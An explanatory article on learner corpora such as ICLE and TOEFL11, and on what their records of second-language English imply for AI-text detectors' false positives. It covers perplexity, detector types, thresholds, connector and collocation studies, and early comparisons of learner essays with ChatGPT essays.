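# What learner corpora reveal about the limits of detecting machine-generated text

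## Second-language writing, learner corpora and AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors score how likely a passage is to have come from a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Schools and universities run them on student essays, many of which are written in a second language. Learner corpora are collections of essays by second-language writers. Many of these collections are older than ChatGPT, so researchers can use them to check how often a detector mistakes a person's writing for a model's.

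In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales, published a case in which a university had relied on such a score. According to the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), the detector in Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, had marked a high percentage of an international student's assignment as AI-generated. The university held a viva (an oral examination) and then a misconduct panel, which found that the student had admitted to translating and paraphrasing with AI. The transcript contains no such admission. The student had said that they used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. Without the supposed admission, the AI charge rested on little except Turnitin's percentage, which is based on wording alone. The university had not looked at notes or drafts, although its own procedures required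 it to, and had not considered whether the detector might be less reliable for someone writing in a second language. The penalty included a retaken module and a 10 per cent cut to the overall degree mark. The OIA upheld the complaint in part, but let stand a separate finding that another person had helped the student more than the proof-reading rules allowed.

Drafts can quickly settle whether a student wrote a paper. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reports that Taylor Hahn, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University, saw Turnitin label more than 90 per cent of a student's paper as machine-written. When Hahn asked for the student's working materials, the student at once produced drafts and highlighted readings, and Hahn concluded that the tool was wrong. Over that spring he also came to think that it flagged international students more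 than others, though this was an impression from his own classes, not a count. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) cites the OIA's cases in calling on British universities to suspend the use of detector scores as primary evidence of misconduct.

Individual cases cannot show whether detectors err more often on second-language writing, or why. To answer these questions, researchers need a large number of essays of undisputed origin, along with information about the writers.

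### Interlanguage and transfer

Linguists call a person's first language the L1 and any language learned later an L2. In 1972 the American linguist Larry Selinker, building on Pit Corder's work on learners' errors, introduced the term interlanguage for a learner's own version of the L2. An interlanguage has its own regularities, some of which exist in neither the L1 nor the target language. For example, *International Corpus of Learner English Version 3* (Granger, Dupont and colleagues, 2020) points out that "mouses" appears in real student essays. A learner who writes it has applied the regular English plural to an irregular noun. Nobody taught the learner that form, and it need not come from the L1. Interlanguage can also stop developing before it reaches the target, which Selinker called fossilization.

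Transfer is the carrying over of features from one language into another, most often from the L1 into the L2. It goes unnoticed where the two languages work alike, because the resulting sentences are correct, but it produces noticeable errors where they differ. Granger and colleagues list "aggressivity" alongside "mouses" and class it only as a coined word, but a French speaker could have built it from *agressivité*.

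A single odd word seldom reveals whether transfer from the writer's first language (L1) caused it, so researchers compare groups. According to Gilquin and Granger (2026), in *L2 English learner varieties*, a feature that appears only among speakers of one L1, or of several related ones, probably comes from that L1, while a feature shared by learners from many unrelated L1s more probably reflects something difficult about English. French speakers' frequent use of "in fact" in interviews, for example, very probably comes from *en fait*. But the inference can be wrong. Gilquin and Granger suspect that Swedish speakers say "sort of" so often because they speak English well, not because of anything in Swedish. If a detector reacts to something that learners of every L1 do, all second-language writers are exposed to it, whereas a reaction to a transferred feature would affect one language group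 and could be hidden in an average over many.

Learners also differ in proficiency. The usual scale is the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which has six levels: A1 (beginner), A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2 (mastery). Researchers generally treat C1 and C2 as advanced.

### What a learner corpus contains

A learner corpus is an electronic collection of texts or speech by language learners, assembled on stated principles and usually stored with details of each learner. The learners must have chosen their own words, which excludes fill-in-the-blank exercises but allows essays on a set question, even though few people write argumentative essays in a foreign language unless a teacher asks them to.

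Sylviane Granger started the International Corpus of Learner English (ICLE) at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium in October 1990. It began with essays by advanced French-speaking learners, and teams in other countries then joined. The first published version, in 2002, had 2.5 million words from 11 first-language backgrounds, and the second, in 2009, had 3.7 million from 16. The third, from 2020, has 9,529 essays totalling 5,766,522 words from 25 backgrounds. UCLouvain's web page for the project, *ICLE*, lists it as the latest version and announced free access for all users from 15 September 2026.

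The writers are university undergraduates, most of them studying English in their third or fourth year. Their average age is 22 and about 77 per cent are women. They learned English mainly in classrooms in countries where it is not the main language, and just over half reported never having stayed in an English-speaking country. About 94 per cent of the texts are argumentative essays, with an average length of 605 words. National teams could choose their own topics, but many drew on a common list. The most popular title, used for 696 essays, is about whether a world dominated by science and technology still has a place for dreaming and imagination.

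Each student filled in a questionnaire about their age, gender, mother tongue, country, other foreign languages, years of English at school and time spent in an English-speaking country. The database also records whether the essay was timed, whether it was part of an exam, and whether the student could use reference tools such as dictionaries and grammars. A researcher can therefore select, for example, all the untimed argumentative essays by French speakers. The project could not record how the students had been taught or with what materials, although Granger and colleagues think this undoubtedly matters.

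Proficiency is the weak point of ICLE's design, because the project defined "advanced" by year of study rather than by a test. The editors later had a professional rater assign CEFR grades to 20 random essays from each of the 25 subcorpora. Of the 500 essays, 61 per cent reached C1 or C2, including all 20 Swedish essays but only two of the Japanese and one of the Chinese. Granger and colleagues call the result tentative because they used one rater and small samples, but gaps that large are unlikely to be accidents of sampling. The Swedish and Chinese parts of ICLE therefore differ in level of English as well as in first language, and a detector that did worse on the Chinese essays might be responding to either difference.

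The ICLE texts are close to what the students handed in. The project first planned to correct trivial errors, but left them in after finding that nobody could reliably say which errors were trivial. This helps detector research, because correcting the spelling would change the probabilities that detectors measure. The editors did replace most quotations and bibliographic references with short codes, so it is best to remove these before running a detector on the essays.

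Researchers identify what is distinctive about learner writing by comparing it with a reference corpus. They call a word or structure overused if learners use it significantly more often than the writers in the reference corpus, and underused if learners use it significantly less often. Neither term implies a mistake. The usual reference for ICLE is the Louvain Corpus of Native English Essays (LOCNESS), which is small next to ICLE. UCLouvain's *LOCNESS* gives its size as 324,304 words, of which 168,400 come from American university students, 95,695 from British university students and 60,209 from British pupils sitting A levels, the exams at the end of secondary school. Gilquin and Granger warn that the choice of reference can change the result, since British and American writers differ, as do novices and experts. They add that the reference writers need not be native speakers.

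The International Corpus Network of Asian Learners of English (ICNALE) also comes up often in work on detectors. Learners in Asia, and native speakers for comparison, write on two topics: whether college students should have part-time jobs, and whether restaurants should ban smoking completely. Shin'ichiro Ishikawa writes that essays must be 200 to 300 words long and that samples outside the rules are generally excluded, which keeps differences in topic and length from distorting comparisons between groups.

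The *ETS Corpus of Non-Native Written English* (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, 2014), usually called TOEFL11, contains 12,100 essays written in 2006 and 2007 for the TOEFL, a test of academic English. The essays cover eight topics and come from test takers with 11 different first languages, with 1,100 essays for each language. Every essay has a score level of low, medium or high.

### Why the date of an essay matters

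OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Before then, very few students had access to a tool that could write a passable essay on demand, so an earlier date is good evidence that a person wrote a text, and this evidence doesn't depend on style. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) apply this reasoning to manuscripts from a commercial editing service. They treat the documents from 2018 to 2022 as human-written, with negligible AI involvement, and count it as an error whenever a detector labels one machine-generated.

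Learner corpora differ in how reliably they contain unaided human writing. TOEFL11 is about as reliable as such corpora get, because test-takers wrote its essays in secure test centres some fifteen years before ChatGPT. In ICLE, around 60 per cent of the essays were untimed, usually written at home, and students wrote 44 per cent with reference tools to hand. This 44 per cent includes all the Korean essays and none of the Brazilian, Pakistani or Tswana ones. Essays written with such tools to hand are human-written but not necessarily unaided, and a dictionary can change which words a learner picks.

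Learner corpora that have circulated for years may have ended up in the training data of the language models that detectors rely on. Models tend to assign high probability to text they have memorised, so an essay from one of these corpora could look machine-made for reasons unrelated to its author's first language. Researchers can partly guard against this by including native-speaker essays that have been public for as long.

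### Perplexity

Most detectors rely on a language model. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)^{-1/N}$$

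where $p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The right-hand form is easier to work by hand: multiply the probabilities together, take the $N$th root, and turn the result upside down.

In an invented example, a language model treats each word of "Smoking should be banned" as one token and gives the words probabilities of 0.01, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, each based on the words before it. The product of these probabilities is 0.0001 and its fourth root is 0.1, so the perplexity, which is the reciprocal of that root, is 10. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If the writer ends with "shunned" instead, and the model gives that word a probability of only 0.006, the product falls to 0.000006 and the perplexity rises to about 20. In an essay of several hundred tokens,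 changing a single word would have a far smaller effect.

Some studies instead report the logarithm of perplexity and call it the entropy of the text. For the first version of the sentence, this logarithm is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

The example also suggests why second-language writing could get low perplexity scores. A learner who knows "banned" but not "shunned" will write "banned", and so will a model most of the time. A small vocabulary and plain sentences lower perplexity, but errors raise it, since a model gives very little probability to "mouses" or to a misspelt word. Whether a learner's essay looks more or less machine-like than a native speaker's therefore depends on how far the plain wording outweighs the errors, which presumably varies with the writer's level and with what a spell-checker has already removed.

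### Three families of detector

Park and colleagues sort detectors into token-statistics methods, zero-shot methods and trained classifiers.

Token-statistics detectors run the text through one language model and reduce the result to a single number. Log-Likelihood averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives the entropy of the text with its sign reversed. Log-Rank uses each token's rank among the model's candidates, ordered from most to least likely. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates at each point, regardless of which token the writer chose, so it differs from the entropy of the text described above. GLTR, from 2019, counts how many tokens fall within the model's top-ranked candidates. All of these methods assume that models keep to likely tokens more than people do.

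Low perplexity may, however, come from the subject and not the author. A short essay on a common exam question is predictable whoever writes it. Zero-shot detectors, which are not trained on labelled examples of human and machine text, try to allow for this by comparing probabilities with one another. DetectGPT makes many small rewordings of a passage and measures how far the probability drops. Text from a model tends to sit at a local peak of probability, so almost any rewording lowers it, while rewording a person's text may well raise it. Binoculars uses two related models. It divides the perplexity of the passage by a baseline, which is how surprising one model's predictions are on average to the other, so that a passage on a predictable subject does not look suspicious merely because its perplexity is low. Tests are needed to show whether such corrections also cancel out the effect of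 a learner's plain style, and Park and colleagues caution that these methods still depend on properties of the language that model probabilities reflect.

Trained classifiers learn from examples instead of applying a fixed formula. Developers collect human text and model text, label each item, and adjust a neural network until it can tell the two apart. RADAR, MAGE and a 2019 detector built on the language model RoBERTa all work this way. Any difference between the two collections can become a cue, even if it is unrelated to who wrote the text. If the human collection has many complex sentences but few learner essays, the detector may treat simple sentences as a sign of machine writing. Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, acknowledged to The Markup that the company's tool does treat more complex writing as more likely to be human. She also said the tool should not share the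 bias found in other detectors, because its training text included work by multilingual students.

### Thresholds and error rates

A detector gives a text a score, and its developer or user must choose the threshold above which it labels the text machine-generated. Detectors that use perplexity do the opposite and label texts below the threshold machine-generated. If the threshold in the earlier example were a perplexity of 15, the detector would label the sentence ending in "banned" machine-generated and the one ending in "shunned" human.

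Suppose that someone runs a detector on 100 essays by people and 100 by a model, with these invented results:

| | Labelled machine-generated | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| 100 essays by people | 5 (false positives) | 95 (true negatives) |
| 100 essays by a model | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector labels machine-generated, here 5 out of 100. The detection rate is the share of model-written texts that it catches, here 80 per cent. The overall accuracy is 87.5 per cent, but this figure does not show which kind of error the detector makes. Since the false positive rate uses only the top row, researchers can measure it on learner essays written before ChatGPT, without any model-written texts. To measure the detection rate, they also need the model-written texts in the bottom row.

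Raising a detector's threshold lowers both its detection rate and its false positive rate, so neither rate means much without the other. A detector that calls everything machine-generated has a perfect detection rate. One token-statistics method that Park and colleagues tested had a false positive rate of 100 per cent on their human-written manuscripts.

A threshold set on one group's writing can also produce more false positives on another's. Suppose the perplexity of native speakers' essays is normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and a developer flags every essay below 40 as machine-generated. The detector would wrongly flag about 2.3 per cent of native speakers' essays. If second-language writers' essays had the same standard deviation but a mean of 50, it would wrongly flag about 16 per cent of them, seven times the rate for native speakers. A developer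 who tested the threshold only on native speakers' essays would miss this higher error rate.

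## What learner corpora record about second-language English

The words and structures that second-language writers choose affect how often a perplexity threshold flags their writing as machine-generated. Linguists have been counting these words and structures in learner corpora since the early 1990s.

Most of this counting follows contrastive interlanguage analysis, a method Granger introduced in 1996, in which researchers compare learners' English with a reference corpus and compare L1 groups with one another.

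Gilquin and Paquot's *Too chatty* reports that French-speaking students in ICLE use *let us* and *let's* in writing more often than native speakers do even in speech. French essays and editorials use the equivalent verb form (*prenons*, "let us take") about as often as the students use *let us*, which suggests transfer from French. But learners with most other first languages also use the phrase more than native academic writers do, including Dutch speakers, whose own language rarely uses the equivalent form in this way, so transfer from French can explain only part of the overuse.

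### Testing for overuse

Suppose that a connector such as *moreover* occurs 240 times in 200,000 words of learner writing and 120 times in 200,000 words of reference writing. Corpus linguists often test such a difference with a statistic called log-likelihood. If the two groups used the word equally often, the 360 occurrences should split in proportion to the size of each corpus, which here means 180 and 180. The statistic measures how far the observed counts $O$ depart from these expected counts $E$:

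$$G^2 = 2\sum O \ln\frac{O}{E} = 2\left(240\ln\frac{240}{180} + 120\ln\frac{120}{180}\right) \approx 2\,(69.04 - 48.66) \approx 40.8$$

If the groups did not really differ, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance in only one in twenty comparisons. A value of 40.8 therefore looks like overwhelming evidence of overuse.

The cutoff of 3.84 is valid only if each word is an independent draw, but a student who uses *moreover* once is more likely to use it again. Suppose that each corpus consists of 400 essays of 500 words, and that 20 of the learners use *moreover* six times each. Those 20 essays supply half of the learners' 240 occurrences. The other 380 learners use the word 63 times per 100,000 words, against 60 in the reference corpus, and a log-likelihood test on their essays alone gives about 0.16. The claim that "learners overuse *moreover*" would therefore be misleading, because a small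 minority uses the word very often and the rest use it about as often as native speakers do.

A safer test uses the essay as the unit of analysis. If no essay in either corpus contains more than one of the remaining occurrences, a t-test on the number per essay gives a *t* of about 4.3. Its square, about 18.5, can be compared with 40.8. The difference is still significant, but the evidence is much weaker than in the word-level test. Durrant and Schmitt (2009) took this approach in *To what extent do native and non-native writers make use of collocations?*, calculating a separate result for each of their 96 texts before comparing the groups, because pooling a whole corpus hides the variation between writers.

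In recorded interviews, Gilquin and Granger found that individual learners tended to favour one or two discourse markers, such as *you know* or *I mean*, and hardly used the rest. Native speakers also had preferences but usually used most of the markers.

Testing many words at once also produces false positives. Gilquin and Paquot examined about 350 words and phrases, so at a significance cutoff of one in twenty, about 17 would appear significant in any one learner group by chance alone. To guard against this, they mainly reported patterns that held for most of the 14 L1 groups in their study.

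### Connectors

Granger and Tyson (1996) found no significant difference between French speakers in ICLE and native students in the overall frequency of connectors. They had expected to confirm teachers' frequent complaint that learners use too many. According to Collet and Ankerstein, Granger and Tyson based this expectation on their experience of marking essays and on the way French uses connectors. The French speakers did differ in which connectors they chose. They overused *indeed*, *in fact* and *moreover*, which add to a point or restate it, and underused *however*, *yet*, *therefore* and *thus*, which mark a contrast or a consequence.

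By contrast, Tapper reports that Altenberg and Tapper (1998) found that advanced Swedish students used fewer connectors overall than the native students in LOCNESS. A total can also hide differences in opposite directions, as it did with the French speakers.

Studies disagree partly because they use different reference corpora. Milton and Tsang (1993) reported that their students in Hong Kong overused the entire range of connectors compared with published English. Leńko-Szymańska (2008) compared several ICLE groups with both British students and professional writers. The British students fell in the middle of the learner groups. The professional writers used the fewest connectors, so nearly every student overuses connectors if professionals are the standard.

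### Common words and safe phrases

Learners rely on words they are sure of. Granger and Rayson (1998) found that French-speaking students overused short everyday adverbs such as *also*, *only*, *so* and *very*, along with the pronouns *I* and *you*, and underused nouns and prepositions, which are common in formal prose. A University of Oslo course text, *Contrastive analysis and learner language*, has a section on "lexical teddy bears", familiar words that learners keep using.

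The same caution appears in how learners combine words. A collocation is a pair of words that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and researchers measure its strength in two ways. If $O$ is the number of times the pair occurs in a large corpus and $E$ the number that chance would produce, then

$$\mathrm{MI} = \log_2\frac{O}{E} \qquad\qquad t = \frac{O-E}{\sqrt{O}}$$

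where MI stands for mutual information. Take a corpus of 100 million words, and two words that each occur 100,000 times in it. Chance would put them side by side about 100 times. If the pair in fact occurs 400 times, its MI is 2 and its t-score is 15. Now take two rarer words, with 2,000 and 800 occurrences, which chance would almost never bring together ($E = 0.016$). If this pair occurs 16 times, its MI is about 10 and its t-score only about 4. High t-scores therefore pick out common pairs such as *hard work* and *good example*, while high MI picks out pairs whose members seldom appear apart, such as *tectonic plates*.

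Durrant and Schmitt extracted 10,839 modifier-noun pairs from their texts, half of which were by native writers, and looked them up in the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of British English. In the longer texts, 39 per cent of the non-native writers' pairs were rare or absent in that corpus (fewer than five occurrences), compared with 48 per cent of the native writers' pairs. Common pairs with a t-score of at least 10 made up 20 per cent of the non-native total and 14 per cent of the native total. Part of this gap came from repetition. In a typical long text, 90 per cent of a native writer's collocations were different, compared with 63 per cent of a non-native writer's. When Durrant and Schmitt counted each pair once per text, the overuse of common pairs shrank and just missed significance, but non-native writers clearly used fewer strongly bound pairs. Pairs with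 a mutual information score of at least 8 made up 5.9 per cent of their total and 9.8 per cent of the native writers'. The shorter texts showed the same tendencies, less reliably.

Half of the long native texts came from the current-affairs magazine *Prospect*, and the rest were coursework by master's students in applied linguistics. The non-native writers were first-year undergraduates and students on preparatory English courses. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore be due to writing experience.

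Granger and Bestgen (2014), in *The use of collocations by intermediate vs. advanced non-native writers*, avoided this by comparing learners only with learners. Two professional raters graded 223 ICLE essays by French, German and Spanish speakers, with a third rater for the 34 essays on which the two were far apart. This produced 128 essays at the intermediate B levels and 95 at the advanced C levels. Both groups used each type of word pair about equally often, but the strength of the pairs differed:

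| Type of pair | Common pairs (t-score 10 or more), B level | Common pairs, C level | Strongly bound pairs (MI 7 or more), B level | Strongly bound pairs, C level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adjacent words | 57.6% | 55.6% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Adjective + noun | 27.3% | 21.6% | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Noun + noun | 17.9% | 19.9% | 24.1% | 33.6% |
| Adverb + adjective | 43.4% | 30.9% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

In the top two rows, advanced learners use fewer common pairs and more strongly bound ones, as Granger and Bestgen predicted from Durrant and Schmitt's results. The other rows only partly fit this prediction. The small rise in common noun pairs is not significant, and neither is the fall in strongly bound adverb-adjective pairs. Advanced learners write *very good* and *more important* less often, but have not yet replaced them with pairs like *virtually impossible*.

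Frequent word pairs matter most for perplexity. In *hard work*, the first word is common, and a language model gives *work* a fairly high probability after it. In *tectonic plates*, *plates* is almost certain after *tectonic*, but *tectonic* is improbable in most essays. An intermediate learner who never uses such words avoids the improbable tokens that would raise perplexity.

### Certainty and the sound of speech

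Academic writers usually qualify their claims, and learners find this hard. Hyland and Milton (1997) showed that Cantonese speakers had considerable trouble conveying the right degree of certainty in English essays. Gilquin and Paquot found a similar pattern across 14 L1s, in 1.5 million words of untimed ICLE essays written with reference tools. Learners underused words that express possibility, such as *apparently*, *presumably* and *likely*, and overused words that express certainty, such as *of course*, *certainly*, *absolutely* and *definitely*.

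Many of the words and phrases that learners overuse are typical of conversation. In the academic part of the British National Corpus, *perhaps* occurs 347 times per million words and *maybe* only 13 times. In the learner essays, *maybe* is more common, at 342 per million against 285 for *perhaps*. Learners also refer to themselves far more than academic writers do, using *it seems to me* where *it seems* would do, or *I would like to talk about* before a new topic, and they often start sentences with *and*.

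Gilquin and Paquot doubt that learners simply write as they speak. The ICLE students in their study had learned English mainly in the classroom, most of them before the web made much informal English available. Textbook lists of connectors probably contributed to the speech-like style of their writing, since many present *so* and *consequently* as interchangeable, with no indication that *so* is more typical of speech. Bilingual dictionaries may have contributed too. The 1998 *Robert & Collins Senior* translated French imperatives almost automatically as *let us*.

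The task also helps explain why ICLE students write *I think* more than the writers of journal articles do, since several of the essay titles end by asking for the student's opinion.

### Lexical diversity and syntactic complexity

Lexical diversity is the variety of words in a text, measured most simply by the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Syntactic complexity covers sentence length, the number of subordinate clauses and the size of noun phrases. Both generally increase with proficiency, although not at a steady rate. Beginners write short clauses side by side. Intermediate learners add subordinate clauses, as in "people who live in cities drive too much", and advanced writers put more of the meaning into noun phrases, as in "excessive car use by city dwellers". The French speakers used fewer nouns and prepositions than native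 students, which is consistent with an intermediate level, but this comparison does not directly measure their proficiency.

Researchers now use measures such as the type-token ratio to predict a learner's level automatically, but text length distorts this ratio. Writers have to repeat common words, so the ratio falls as an essay grows, and a 250-word essay will look more varied than a 600-word one by the same person. Length also affects how much learners differ from native speakers. In texts of around 3,000 words, Durrant and Schmitt found 63 different collocations per hundred for learners and 90 for native speakers. In texts of around 600 words, the figures were 90 and 96. A student's small stock of phrases may therefore go unnoticed in a short exam essay but become obvious in a term paper.

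### Tagging errors

Software can count words in raw essays, but counting errors requires a person to find them first. The team at Louvain developed a scheme in which an annotator marks each error with a code for its type and adds a correction. An Italian-speaking student in ICLE wrote that the death of the climber Alison Hargreaves must "touch every woman and force them to reflect about their responsibility towards family", except that the student's sentence has no *must*, so the verbs lack their endings. In the scheme's original notation, the code stands in brackets before the error and the correction follows between dollar signs:

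```
(GVN) touch $touches$ every woman and (GVN) force $forces$
them to (XVPR) reflect about $reflect on$ their
responsibility towards family
```

GVN (grammar, verb, number) marks a verb that does not agree with its subject, and XVPR marks a verb with the wrong preposition. Another annotator might also tag *them*, since it refers back to the singular *every woman*, or might accept it as normal English. Gilquin and Granger therefore advise having more than one annotator and checking how far they agree. They add that annotators sometimes cannot tell what the learner meant, so several corrections are equally plausible.

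Transfer explains little in this sentence. Italian verbs change their endings for every person, and the Italian for "reflect" takes *su*, "on", so a word-for-word translation would have produced correct English in both places. Learners with many L1s drop the *-s*. Other errors depend more on the L1. Korean has no articles, and a Korean speaker in ICLE wrote that money is not "only important thing" in choosing a job. Granger and Bestgen had to correct *correspondance*, the French spelling, in their sample before counting its word pairs. Speakers of Dutch, which has articles, or of Spanish, which spells the word differently, have less reason to make the same mistakes.

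Errors become rarer as learners improve, but not all at the same pace. Thewissen (2013) tagged essays from ICLE for 45 types of error and compared four levels, from lower intermediate to near-native. She measured errors against the number of opportunities to make them. Ten wrong tenses are a more serious problem in an essay with 50 verbs than in one with 500, and a count per thousand words could miss this difference. Spelling errors and wrong prepositions after verbs became less frequent and then levelled off, while errors in noun number (singular or plural) declined steadily across the levels. Tense errors did not decrease.

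An error count also misses the structures learners avoid. Möller (2017) compared two groups of learners on the English passive, using both a corpus and a test in which they turned active sentences into passive ones. The gap between the groups was wider in the test, possibly because learners who found the passive difficult could leave it out of their essays. Several ICLE groups use the passive significantly less often than native students.

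### Novice writers and non-native writers

Most of the writers in learner corpora are students, and native English-speaking students also have to learn to write essays. A researcher who compares ICLE with journal articles or newspapers may therefore mistake something all inexperienced writers do for a feature of second-language English. Gilquin and Paquot added the native students' essays in LOCNESS to their comparison and found that these students used *maybe* and *I think* more than academic writers but less than learners. Within LOCNESS, preliminary results suggested that the A-level pupils wrote in a more spoken style than the university students.

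In *A multi-corpus approach to the placement of however*, Dupont and Granger (2025) tried to separate the two influences. They coded the position of all 7,497 uses of *however* as a connector in 8,299 ICLE essays from 24 L1 groups, 175 essays by American students from LOCNESS, and 4,180 newspaper editorials. Both the learners and the American students put it at the start of the sentence about 80 per cent of the time, while the editorial writers did so about a third of the time. The editorial writers preferred to put it after the subject or opening phrase, as in "Russia, however, has failed", a position that draws attention to a contrast or a change of topic.

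The two groups of students also made the same punctuation mistakes. They left out a comma next to *however* in 11 per cent of cases in ICLE and 11.5 per cent in LOCNESS, and joined two sentences with only a comma before *however* in 6 per cent and 7.5 per cent. The editorials had almost none of these errors, but newspapers employ editors to remove them, so the contrast with professional writing is probably a little exaggerated.

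The placement of *however* varied with the writer's first language, but native speakers as a group did not clearly differ from learners. Turkish, Spanish, Lithuanian and Portuguese speakers put it at the start of the sentence nearly every time. Dutch and German speakers did so only about half the time, which made them closer to the editorials than the American students were. Dupont and Granger point out that the more flexible groups tended to score higher in ICLE's small sample of CEFR ratings. Proficiency could explain part of the apparent effect of first language, and so could teaching, since textbooks in China, for example, strongly favour connectors at the start of the sentence.

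These results concern one connector in one genre. Dupont and Granger still regard native-speaker status as important for grammar, word formation and set phrases. Gilquin and Paquot likewise found that native students handled phrases better than learners, although the native students shared the learners' chatty style to some extent. Granger (1997), however, found that native students produced more dangling participles than learners, as in "Walking home, the rain started".

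### Topic, time and other influences

The essay question strongly affects which word pairs are frequent in a learner corpus. In Granger and Bestgen's sample, the most common adjective-noun pair is *military service*, with 80 occurrences, and the most common noun-noun pair is *university degrees*. *More equal* ranks fourth among adverb-adjective pairs, well above *very good*, and George Orwell's *Animal Farm* also appears in the list. These pairs are frequent because the French, German and Spanish speakers who wrote the essays were answering set questions on these subjects. Durrant and Schmitt raised the same concern about their native-speaker essays from LOCNESS, which were all on British sovereignty in Europe, and added newspaper articles to widen the range of topics.

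Time limits can also produce differences that look like effects of L1. Gilquin and Granger cite Ädel (2008) on this point, and for this reason Gilquin and Paquot kept only untimed essays written with reference tools. Interview data can have similar problems. Götz (2019) studied hesitations such as *erm* in recorded interviews and found that Greek learners hesitated more often than expected. However, none of them had stayed in an English-speaking country and all their interviewers were women. Learners in general hesitated more in both circumstances, so the difference may not be an effect of Greek.

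### The objection to a native norm

In 1983 the linguist Robert Bley-Vroman coined the term "comparative fallacy" for studying learners by comparing them with native speakers. Such a comparison can hide the rules of the learner's interlanguage. A learner might, for example, write *the* before anything the reader already knows about and use no article anywhere else. An error count would list dozens of missing *a*'s and suggest a shaky grasp of articles, but it would not show that the learner is following a simple and completely consistent rule. Aston (2008), in *It's only Human…*, also objects to the terms "overuse" and "underuse" in learner corpus research, arguing that they imply learners should always try to conform to native speakers.

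Granger replied in 2015 with a revised version of her method. The reference corpus can now be writing by competent second-language users, and a researcher can use several reference corpora at once, as Dupont and Granger did with texts by students and editorial writers. The method also gives more weight to variation among learners, including their proficiency and their exposure to English. Learner corpus researchers add that they use "overuse" to describe a frequency, not to judge it.

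This reply answers the complaint about native speakers well but does less to answer Bley-Vroman's deeper point, since a skilled Swedish writer of English is as much an outside standard for a Korean beginner as an American is. Comparing learners with each other helps, but frequency lists alone seldom reveal a learner's rules. Domínguez and Arche reject the objection altogether, arguing in *The ‘Comparative Logic’ and why we need to explain interlanguage grammars* that the warning against such comparisons has no justification in theory or method.

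A developer who sets a detector's threshold using native speakers' essays and applies it to everyone is already measuring learners by a native norm. Researchers need to compare learners with native speakers too, to find out how much this harms the learners.

### What follows for detection

Learner corpora record frequencies that shift with L1, level and task, not a single second-language style that a detector could recognise or a developer could correct for. Most of these frequencies are too low to characterise a single essay. Learners use *maybe* some 26 times as often as academic writers, but at 342 occurrences per million words it would appear about 0.2 times in a 600-word essay, so most learner essays would not contain it. *Native vs. non-native English*, which compared advanced Polish learners with native speakers on the same timed task, similarly concluded that some differences become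 visible only in larger samples. Perplexity, which combines every word of an essay into one score, could reflect many small tendencies that no reader would notice.

Learners' errors raise perplexity and their safe wording lowers it, but the two do not change together as learners improve. Spelling and preposition errors decline early and then level off, while a preference for common word pairs still separates B-level from C-level writers. The most predictable essays may therefore come from learners in the middle, who have stopped making most of the obvious mistakes but still choose their words cautiously. Errors would partly protect beginners from being flagged as machine-generated, as vocabulary would for advanced writers. This is a conjecture from separate studies, and testing it would require detector scores on essays with CEFR grades.

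Such a test would also have to report results separately by proficiency level, first language and task. The false positive rate for Chinese speakers' timed essays on a smoking ban cannot be used as an estimate of the rate for Swedish speakers' term papers. An average over all second-language writers would depend on how many texts of each kind the researcher happened to include.

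## Learner essays and model essays compared

Researchers look for signs of machine writing by giving a language model the same essay question as a group of students and counting features in both sets of essays. The choice of students limits what this comparison can show. If model essays contain fewer mistakes than learner essays, the difference may only show that the model writes good English, as native students and advanced learners also do. A feature helps show whether a person or a model wrote an essay only if model essays differ on it from the essays of both second-language and native writers.

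### Early studies of ChatGPT

Much of the later work builds on *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* by Herbold and colleagues (2023). According to Fujiwara (2024), in *A Study on Differences between GPT-generated and ENS-written Essays* (ENS stands for English native speakers), Herbold and colleagues compared ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4 with non-native speakers writing on secondary-school topics. The model essays were longer and of higher quality, and often gave each point its own paragraph instead of linking points with connectors.

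Mizumoto, Yasuda and Tamura (2024), in *Identifying ChatGPT-generated texts in EFL students' writing*, partly repeated this study with 140 first-year university students in Japan. Of these, 125 wrote alone, 13 used ChatGPT to proofread, and two had it write the whole essay. The researchers then generated 123 more essays imitating those two. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, easily identified ChatGPT's essays. These had more varied vocabulary, more complex syntax and fewer grammatical errors, while the students used more modal verbs and more expressions of uncertainty, as Fredrick and Craven (2025) report in *Lexical diversity, syntactic complexity, and readability*. But 123 imitations of two essays are probably more alike than essays that 123 students generated with their own prompts, which would have made them easier to classify.

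OpenAI has since replaced the versions of ChatGPT in both studies.

### Later studies

Fredrick and Craven also ran their own comparison, using essays that students in the United Arab Emirates wrote under supervision in 30 minutes. Zhang and Crosthwaite (2025), in *More human than human?*, compared coursework essays from an Australian university with essays ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. Bagni (2025), in *Writing with a Reader in Mind*, transcribed handwritten exam essays by his own first-year students in Italy and counted metadiscourse, the words writers use to organise a text, show their attitude and address the reader. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, recruited equal numbers of L1 and L2 writers of English through an online subject pool and gave everyone the same TOEFL question. It is the only one of these studies in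 which L1 and L2 writers did the same task.

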